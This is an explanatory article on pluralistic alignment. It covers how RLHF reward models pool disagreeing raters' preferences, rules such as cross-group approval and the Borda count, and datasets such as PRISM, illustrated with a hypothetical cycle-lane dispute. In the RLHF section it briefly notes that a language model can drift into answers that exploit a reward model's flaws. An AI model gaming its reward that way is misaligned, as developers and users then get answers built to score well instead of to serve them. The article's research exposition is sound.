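# Cross-Group Approval and Other Pluralistic Alignment Targets for Language Models

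## Why does a language model need a rule for handling disagreement?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Prediction alone does not guarantee a helpful answer, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. An alignment target is the rule for deciding which outputs count as good, given what people prefer. When people mostly agree, for example that a bread recipe should include flour, the rule hardly needs stating. When they disagree, as they do over abortion, a religious custom or the use of a street, the developer has to decide how the disagreement should affect the answer.

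Developers who don't choose a rule for handling disagreement still use one, because the usual way of training on human judgments pools them and gives each answer a single score. Research on the alternatives is called pluralistic alignment. One alternative, cross-group approval (often called bridging), gives an answer a high score only if groups that otherwise disagree all approve of it.

### How comparisons become a score

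The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games, for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily define it. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. About an hour of the person's time was enough to teach the backflip.

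In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and to the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers by hand, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per set. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

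The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Only the gap between scores affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its internal numbers to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

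The language model then trains to maximize

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where τ is a number that the developer sets. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why the second term is there. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model that trains on its scores without restraint can drift into answers that exploit its flaws.

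Some developers now skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization. Liu and colleagues point out that this technique still assumes that each answer has one underlying score, so it does not solve the problem of disagreement.

Preference training is still current practice. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, includes an RLHF stage in which a ready-made reward model supplies every score, without new human labels. A developer who uses a ready-made reward model also inherits whatever its makers did about disagreement, perhaps without knowing what that was.

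### What a single score cannot show

Suppose that 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them choose A. In this simplest case, the fitted gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4 points. These people might find the answers about equally good and lean slightly towards A, or 60 might think A is right and B an outrage while the other 40 think the reverse. Both cases produce the same totals and therefore the same scores, and the language model trains only on the scores.

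Training can then widen the lead. Under the formula above, the optimal model multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/τ). If the starting model writes A and B equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained model writes A about 58 times for every B. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a 60–40 split among people can still lead the model to write A almost every time.

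The Bradley–Terry model allows people to choose differently, but only by chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This is sensible when raters compare clips of a backflip, since a vote for the clumsier clip is probably a mistake. It makes less sense for a question about abortion, where raters may disagree because their values differ. As Liu and colleagues put it, the standard model assumes that every annotator shares the same preference mechanism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for building models that serve people with different values, object that this treats human variation as noise when it is signal.

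The contractors in the GPT-3 work had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had just one contractor label most of the comparisons, so for most pairs we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have disagreed. Some of the disagreement surely came from carelessness or near ties, but Ouyang and colleagues did not assume that all of it did. They warned that it may be wrong to follow the average labeler's preference where labelers disagree, and suggested that labelers from a minority group might deserve extra weight on text that mostly affects that group.

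The pooled score can be biased even though it ignores who the raters were. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions implicit in reward models' scores with those of different social groups and reports that the models consistently favor some groups' opinions over others'.

### Six alignment targets

Liu and colleagues see the central difficulty as deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a particular group's preference, an individual's preference, or some robust combination. In alignment terms, this is the choice of a target. The default is the *majority-preference reward model*, a single reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons without regard to who made them.

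Under *cross-group approval*, an answer earns a high score only when groups that usually disagree all approve of it, so scoring requires a record of who approved. The idea comes from deliberation tools and social platforms, where the task is to rank things that people have already written. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) contrasts it with engagement-based ranking, in which a platform promotes whatever is most likely to keep users clicking and replying. Since divisive posts hold attention, engagement-based ranking rewards people for writing them. A bridging system would promote posts that draw positive reactions from audiences who normally differ. For example, engagement ranking tends to favor an article about immigration that leaves users ranting, while bridging tends to favor one that helps the opposing sides understand each other.

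Ovadya could already point to some partial examples. Policy-makers in Taiwan had used a tool called Polis to find views that bridged divides, and the United Nations had used another, Remesh, in Libya. Twitter was testing Birdwatch, later Community Notes, which let users attach context to tweets and considered whether the people who found a note helpful had different perspectives. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems*, the goal of reducing division is understanding and respect across divides, not making everyone believe the same things. The stakes are higher in one way for language models, because a score used in training directly shapes what the model writes, while a score that ranks posts affects which of them people see.

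Sorensen and colleagues named the next three targets in 2024. *Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as a school of political thought. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it, so a view that 30% of that population holds appears in about 30% of the model's answers.

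The sixth target is *jury learning*, which Sorensen and colleagues take from 2022 work by Gordon and colleagues. A system predicts how individual raters would judge an answer, then uses the verdict of a jury whose make-up the developer chooses.

A developer cannot simply adopt all of these at once. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a single model may be unable to satisfy even their own three definitions, since covering every view in one answer can conflict with giving each view at its natural frequency. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, still organize the field by these definitions, but they add a second dimension, which is whose preferences define success. A model might match a country's opinions and still misrepresent a subgroup within it. They also distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the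 range of preferences and how common each one is. Cross-group approval aims for the broadly acceptable response, while Overton pluralism represents the range of preferences and distributional pluralism represents how common each one is.

### A running example: parking or cycle lanes

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a town asks a language model whether to replace street parking with cycle lanes. Of 100 people, 55 support the lanes, 35 oppose them, and 10 are disabled residents who must park at their doors. Each person belongs to only one group. The model could give any of five answers, and the table shows each answer's approval rate in each group, which is the share of the group that approves of it.

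| Answer | Content | Supporters (55 people) | Opponents (35 people) | Disabled residents (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Argues for replacing the parking with cycle lanes | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Against | Argues for keeping the parking | 10% | 95% | 60% |
| Compromise | Proposes a one-year trial and does not mention access | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| All Views | Sets out the case of each group | 65% | 65% | 70% |
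| Access | Puts the disabled residents' case for parking at their doors | 30% | 40% | 95% |

The last column, for disabled residents, doesn't match either camp. Most of them approve of Against because it keeps their parking spaces, not necessarily because they dislike cycling. Compromise has low approval among them because the trial would still leave them without a space at the door for a year.

Adding the groups together loses most of this information. The "For" answer wins approval from about 57 of the 100 people. An answer that 57% of each group approved of would reach the same total, but the town would receive it very differently.

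Approval also differs from the comparisons that train a reward model, because people can approve of as many answers as they like. Each column therefore adds up to well over 100%. A supporter who approves of both For and Compromise may still strongly prefer one of them, and the approval rates alone do not show which.

Someone chose the three groups. Any cross-group score requires a partition, which is a division of people into groups. If a town clerk had asked only "for or against?", the clerk would have recorded two groups, and the ten people who need to park at their doors would have been split between them.

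## What do people disagree about when they rate an answer differently?

The approval rates for the cycle-lane answers show who approved, but not why. The reasons matter to a developer because a clearer question or a more careful rater can remove some disagreements but not others.

### Six kinds of disagreement

Two people may rate the same answer differently for at least six reasons. The examples in the table again come from the imaginary town.

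| Kind of disagreement | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | One rater thinks the question concerns a single street, another the whole town | They agree once the question names the street |
| Taste | Two raters both accept the one-year trial, but one wants a shorter answer | They still differ over two answers with the same content and a different length or style |
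| Conflicting values | One rater puts clean air first, another the freedom to drive | They still differ after agreeing on the facts, and about towns where neither has a stake |
| Conflicting interests | A disabled resident and a cyclist need the same strip of road | They stop differing when the stakes change, for example when the town builds a parking bay at the resident's door |
| Disputed facts | Two shopkeepers both want more customers but disagree about whether the lanes would bring them | Their ratings converge once both accept the same evidence, such as sales figures from a trial |
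| Rating error | A tired rater clicks on the wrong answer | The same rater gives the same answer a different rating on another day |

One rating often has several causes. A shopkeeper who opposes the lanes may expect to lose trade, may be wrong about how many of her customers drive, and may dislike councils telling people how to travel. Values and interests are especially hard to separate, since people often describe what suits them as what is right. One could separate them by asking her about the same plan in a town where she has no shop, since her values would be the same but she would have no trade to lose.

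Raters can also seem to disagree about facts when the question is ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia came into being in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Raters who prefer different years may know the same history.

The rating instructions can be ambiguous too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking these raters twice won't expose the problem, because each is consistent, so someone has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

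Trained raters still disagree over values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety tests of mental-health AI, attributes disagreement among expert raters to the frameworks and norms they apply rather than to their demographics.

### What everyday preference data contain

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of mostly everyday requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five raters per pair. The team counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better, and left out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

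The team then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, and they add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
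| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement over length, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Raters also disagreed when a request was underspecified. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt for the user's next input.

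The "errors" row covers errors in the answer, which one rater may miss and another may forgive, so it only partly overlaps with rating error. The team concludes that most disagreement in these datasets reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This conclusion calls for some caution because the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and a rater who picked the shorter answer may have had another reason. As a check, three of the researchers labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

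Of the six kinds of disagreement, these are mostly taste and ambiguity. Values matter mainly in disagreements about refusals, and conflicting interests hardly matter, as one would expect when the questions are about things like necklaces. A developer would learn little about how people divide over abortion even from a large amount of such data.

### Asking about contested subjects

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect disagreements that don't come up in everyday requests. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who first filled in a survey about themselves and their values. They then asked each person to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something people in the participant's community would argue about.

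PRISM holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The team told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, which should remove much of the disagreement about length.

The participants wrote about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Formatting and refusals, which were prominent in *Diverging Preferences*, accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% includes differences in quality and noise as well as differences in values.

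The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. The small open model Mistral 7B gained seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B dropped seven places among those in Asia. Claude 2 did well in the unguided conversations and badly in the controversial ones. The individual shifts are somewhat uncertain, because the team found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

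Some of the differences in ratings could have arisen because people asked different things. To check this, the team looked for people who had asked the same question. One cluster, on whether God exists, included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Ratings still differed when the question was the same.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers on the screen. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should share their values. When Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate how important this was from 0 to 100, the average was 54, with replies spread widely on both sides. The average importance ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all above 85.

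### How much of the disagreement is error?

Having the same person rate the same thing twice directly measures how consistent their ratings are. Most datasets contain no repeats, but PRISM has some by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person. In a fifth of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

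They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

Carelessness explains only part of this inconsistency, since raters who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Some people have no opinion and give a rating because the form requires one. Others form a view on the spot that depends on which consideration comes to mind first. *Rating error* is a fair name for slips and for ratings with no opinion behind them, but it fits less well when someone is undecided between two views.

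Raters' errors may not cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient, and excluding them reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that working conditions distort labels by changing the state raters are in.

These results qualify *Diverging Preferences* without refuting it. The causes of disagreement it proposes are sensible, but without repeat ratings we can't tell whether a rater consistently prefers short answers or just happened to prefer one at the time.

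### When the answers are too alike

PRISM participants could rate only the responses that models wrote. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked whether models' responses vary enough to reveal people's disagreements.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Llama, Meta's language model. The other three were selected to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reason, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The researchers then had 21 models answer the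 same prompts freely and used another model to judge where each answer fell on the scales.

In every country, people's scores were spread across both scales. Almost all the models, writing in English, scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one.

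Some of the spread among people must be chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, so each score averages perhaps seven choices, and someone who picked at random would often score far from the middle. But chance doesn't explain why 21 models all lean the same way.

Suppose the town samples four answers from its model and all four are versions of Compromise. The disabled residents dislike all of them, and nobody learns that 95% of those residents would have approved of Access. Selecting by cross-group approval can then only yield the least bad version. A jury of disabled residents could do no better, and a developer pursuing Overton or distributional pluralism could not discover the missing view from ratings of these four answers. If the raters only pick a favorite, their choices will look like differences of taste, because the answers differ only in wording.

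Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, each of whom consistently favored one end of one scale. The team trained models on the raters' choices among answers to PRISM's opening prompts. Training barely moved the models towards the chosen value when the answers came from repeated sampling of one model or from PRISM's original 21 models. The team then prompted a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Models fine-tuned on choices among these answers beat their originals about 70 to 90% of the time, according to the same judge that had simulated the raters.

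They used it to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The overlapping ratings show where people differ, and the explanations give some idea why.

Researchers still disagree about how alike models' answers are in general. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8, on a measure where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody measured how alike people's answers would be. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceed 0.8,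 because both answer the same prompt. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also found that prompting reliably makes answers more diverse, which fits the success of negatively correlated sampling.

### Polarization and diversity

Two populations can disagree equally often but in different ways. People may fall into a few opposed blocs (*polarization*), or they may hold many scattered views that are hard to predict from the group they belong to (*diversity*).

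An example from Wu and Bodhwani shows how an overall figure can hide a difference between groups. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes, the total is 50%, the same as if each group were evenly split. Agreement rates within and across groups distinguish the two cases. In the polarized case, two random members of the same group agree 68% of the time, and two random people from different groups agree 32% of the time. In the evenly split case, both rates are 50%.

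A survey of young Malaysians, which Chua and colleagues cite, comes closer to polarization. Overall, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Still, a substantial minority of each group did not share the group's majority view.

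Demographic groups are often much less uniform than that. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Yet agreement about toxicity among men, or among women, was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was similarly low among liberals and among conservatives. The results of the survey behind Community Alignment also look more like diversity, since people's scores in each country had a single peak around the balanced position instead of two separate peaks.

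A forced choice may also make people look more opposed than they are. Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysians accept as many answers as they liked. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. But participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each verdict had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two such answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence of rival cultural perspectives than it may seem. The study does show that many people will accept an answer they might not have picked.

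Cross-group approval works better when raters are polarized than when their views are diverse. If raters form two clear blocs, they can be grouped by bloc, and an answer that both groups approve of has support across the divide. If their views are scattered, most ways of dividing them produce groups with a similar mix of views. Each group's approval rate is then close to the overall rate, so the cross-group score is much like an ordinary average.

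The other targets have different problems. An Overton answer can describe two camps in a paragraph, but would need several pages to cover forty scattered opinions. Jury learning predicts individuals, so it doesn't need blocs, but it does need enough ratings to tell individuals apart. Distributional pluralism can match the overall frequencies whether or not opinions form blocs, but when there are two blocs, matching the overall frequencies doesn't guarantee that the model represents either one correctly.

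## Whose preferences does an ordinary reward model follow?

The majority-preference reward model has a slightly misleading name, because fitting its scores doesn't involve counting majorities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores rank answers by their average win rate. An answer's win rate against one rival is the share of raters who prefer it to that rival, and its average win rate is the mean over all its rivals. The top-scoring answer is often, but not always, the one that most people prefer to each of the others.

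Ranking by average win rate amounts to an old voting rule, the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. With five candidates, a candidate can earn at most four points per voter, so one that averages 2.8 has a win rate of 70%.

### Why the scores follow win rates

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. To fit the scores, the developer needs a measure of how badly they match the raters' choices. This measure is the loss, and for one comparison it is

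−log P(the choice the rater made)

The loss is close to zero if the model thought the choice very likely, and large if it thought the choice very unlikely. If a share p of raters prefer A to B, the average loss on that pair is

−p log P(A over B) − (1 − p) log P(B over A)

Fitting means finding the scores with the lowest total loss over all pairs. Raising A's score by a small amount changes the loss on this pair at the rate

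P(A over B) − p

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. If the model predicts that 50% of raters will choose A and 60% do, the rate is negative, so a higher score for A would reduce the loss. At the lowest total loss, no small change to any score helps. For each answer, the differences between predicted and actual shares must therefore add up to zero across its rivals, so its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The model may still be wrong about individual pairs, provided that the errors cancel.

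The answer with the higher actual win rate always gets the higher score. Suppose A's actual win rate is higher than B's. If the model scored A no higher than B, it would give A no better a chance than B against any third answer, and at most a 50% chance against B itself. A's predicted average win rate then could not exceed B's. But the predicted rates equal the actual ones, so A must have the higher score.

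The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there are unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give any answer any score. If some answers are compared with weaker alternatives than others are, their win rates are no longer comparable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty for large scores, because the score of an answer that never loses a comparison would otherwise grow without limit. The penalty doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

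### The pooled winner in the town

We assume that each person in the town ranks the five cycle-lane answers by their group's approval rates and makes no mistakes. Supporters, for example, rank For first, then Compromise, All Views, Access and Against. The table shows the percentage of the 100 people who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. The last column gives the scores that a Bradley–Terry fit would produce, set so that they add up to zero.

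| Answer | Over For | Over Against | Over Compromise | Over All Views | Over Access | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 45 | 55 | – | 90 | 90 | 70% | 0.69 |
| For | – | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55% | 0.17 |
| All Views | 45 | 65 | 10 | – | 90 | 52.5% | 0.08 |
| Against | 45 | – | 45 | 35 | 35 | 40% | −0.34 |
| Access | 45 | 65 | 10 | 10 | – | 32.5% | −0.60 |

The "For" option beats every rival by 55 to 45, so majority rule picks it. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the possibility of not choosing a Condorcet winner among the known flaws that reward models inherit from the Borda count. Here the reward model picks "Compromise", which is the second choice of 90 people, while "For" is the first choice of 55 and the last choice of the other 45.

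For the pair that matters most, the fitted scores predict that 63% of people prefer Compromise to For, but only 45% do. Training then exaggerates the error. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the optimal trained model writes Compromise nearly 200 times as often as For, although most people in the town prefer For.

Many people would consider this a better outcome than the one under majority rule, because Compromise has 75% approval in both camps, while For has 10% approval outside its own camp. But the reward model has no information about camps, and only 20% of the disabled residents approve of Compromise. They are too few to change the result. Even if all ten ranked For first and Compromise last, Compromise would still lead by 67.5% to 65%. Majority rule would give them no more influence, since the 55 supporters can make For win however everyone else votes.

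### The winner depends on the other answers

If the developer collects comparisons only between For and Against, the reward model ranks For higher, because 55 people prefer it. For still ranks first when Compromise is added, with an average win rate of 55%, against 50% for Compromise and 45% for Against. Compromise ranks first only if the comparisons also include All Views or Access, because Compromise beats each of them by 90 to 10. Whether For or Compromise ranks first can therefore depend on whether the developer includes another answer that has no chance of winning.

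This is a familiar weakness of the Borda count in elections, where voters at least know who the candidates are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that the analogy with voting is imperfect, because a language model can write a vast range of answers and changes as the developer collects data. A win rate therefore measures how often an answer beats whatever the model happened to write. If the model tends to write weak versions of Access, raters will repeatedly compare Compromise with those, and Compromise's win rate will rise without anyone liking it more.

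Raters who understand this may have a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as a further weakness. But misreporting successfully is difficult. If all 55 supporters dishonestly put Compromise last and changed nothing else, All Views would win with about 66%, and they like it even less than Compromise. To get For, they would have to coordinate, with different people ranking different answers dishonestly low.

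### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on everyone's comparisons makes it mention the grant less. This saves the well-off students a little reading, but some low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

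A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably make up for this, even with unlimited comparisons. In their proof, people compare two answers, and everyone values the first at zero. In one version, half of them value the second answer at 3 and half at −1, averaging 1. In the other, the values are 1 and −3, averaging −1. People split 50–50 both times, so the comparisons are identical even though the second answer is better on average in one version and worse in the other.

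The proof assumes that raters choose consistently. Real raters waver when two options are nearly tied, so repeat ratings, where they exist, would give some idea of how much people care. It is also not obvious that strong feelings should count for more. A rule that gave them full weight would give influence to whoever held, or claimed to hold, the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

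A user's income is one example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Another is the standard raters apply. To test its effect, the team used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two responses and others had picked the less harmful. They trained three reward models, one on each kind of label and one on both combined. Each model then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

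The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the mixed model, which was trained on both. The team also trained a model that returns a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range where the labels conflict. Judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher to 13%. This model picked the response that raters found more helpful 66% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary mixed model, at 68%.

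The researchers had created part of the conflict themselves. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which standard the raters had used, so a reward model could learn when to apply each. To hide this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons using the opposite standard. They also scored only ready-made responses and did not train a chatbot on the scores. The experiment shows that a pooled score can hide a conflict with serious consequences, but not how often this happens in ordinary training data.

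### Two tests from voting theory

A voting rule can also be judged by whether it meets basic requirements, called axioms. Ge and colleagues apply two of them to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's preferences on each pair fit together into a single ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

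The town's reward model fails the second test because the majority ranking is For, Compromise, All Views, Access, Against, while the win rates put Compromise first and Against ahead of Access. It does pass the first test, as the Borda count always does when everyone ranks every answer. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A's win rate must be higher than B's.

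Ge and colleagues show that a less flexible reward model can fail to follow even a unanimous preference. They study linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports their result that linear models fail both tests under a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features, one of which everyone prefers. Because their scores must be almost equal, ranking them the wrong way round adds very little to the loss. The other comparisons therefore determine the weights, which may give the unanimous favorite the lower score.

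It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. Many reward models end in a linear step. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for instance, built theirs by putting a linear layer on top of a language model. But training also adjusts the features that go into that layer, so the model is more flexible than the models the theorem covers. Ranking two nearly tied answers in the wrong order is also a minor error by itself. The result is more worrying for new answers that no one has rated, because the reward model can score them only from their features.

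According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), switching to a linear rule based on Copeland's rule fixes both failures. Copeland's rule ranks each option by how many rivals it beats by a majority. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines the same two axioms when each voter has compared only some of the answers.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* assumes that a ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. The case for unanimity is very strong, but the town gives some reason to doubt the case for majorities, because a rule that passes the majority test must rank For first even though 90% of the people outside the supporters' camp don't approve of it.

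Checking whether a rule satisfies an axiom also doesn't measure how much people lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the average satisfaction that the best available option would give to the average satisfaction that the chosen option gives. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always choose the option with the highest average satisfaction. With a distortion of 10, the best option could give ten times as much average satisfaction as the chosen one.

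In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. For option B, 90% of people value it at 3 and the rest at 1, for an average of 2.8. Everyone values option C at 2. In pairwise comparisons, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first, although A is the majority's choice and has the highest average value. The ratio of A's average value to B's is 6 divided by 2.8, or about 2.1, so the distortion of the Borda count is at least that high.

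Distortion measures average satisfaction, so we can't use it to decide how to divide that satisfaction between groups. A rule with low distortion might still deny the disabled residents a parking space every time if the others gained enough.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Developers often have several ratings of the same answer and must decide what to do when they conflict. Ali and colleagues used their US and German survey to compare ways of handling such conflicts in training. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The team generated the answers with a model without safety filters, sometimes telling it to write as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and on average their ratings differed in 85%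 of cases, including small differences such as "agree" against "strongly agree".

Which groups differed depended on the quality being rated. The 18% gap between men and women over toxicity is a difference in odds, so if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds that conservatives would rate an answer as more emotionally aware were 27% higher than for liberals, and the odds for Black participants were 44% higher than for White participants. But toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by political orientation or ethnicity, nor did helpfulness ratings differ significantly between men and women. Grouping people by a single trait may therefore reveal disagreement about one quality but none of the disagreement about another.

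The researchers then trained seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 3.5 points more than training on men's. The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which matched two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. That agreement doesn't show which model Black or conservative participants would have preferred.

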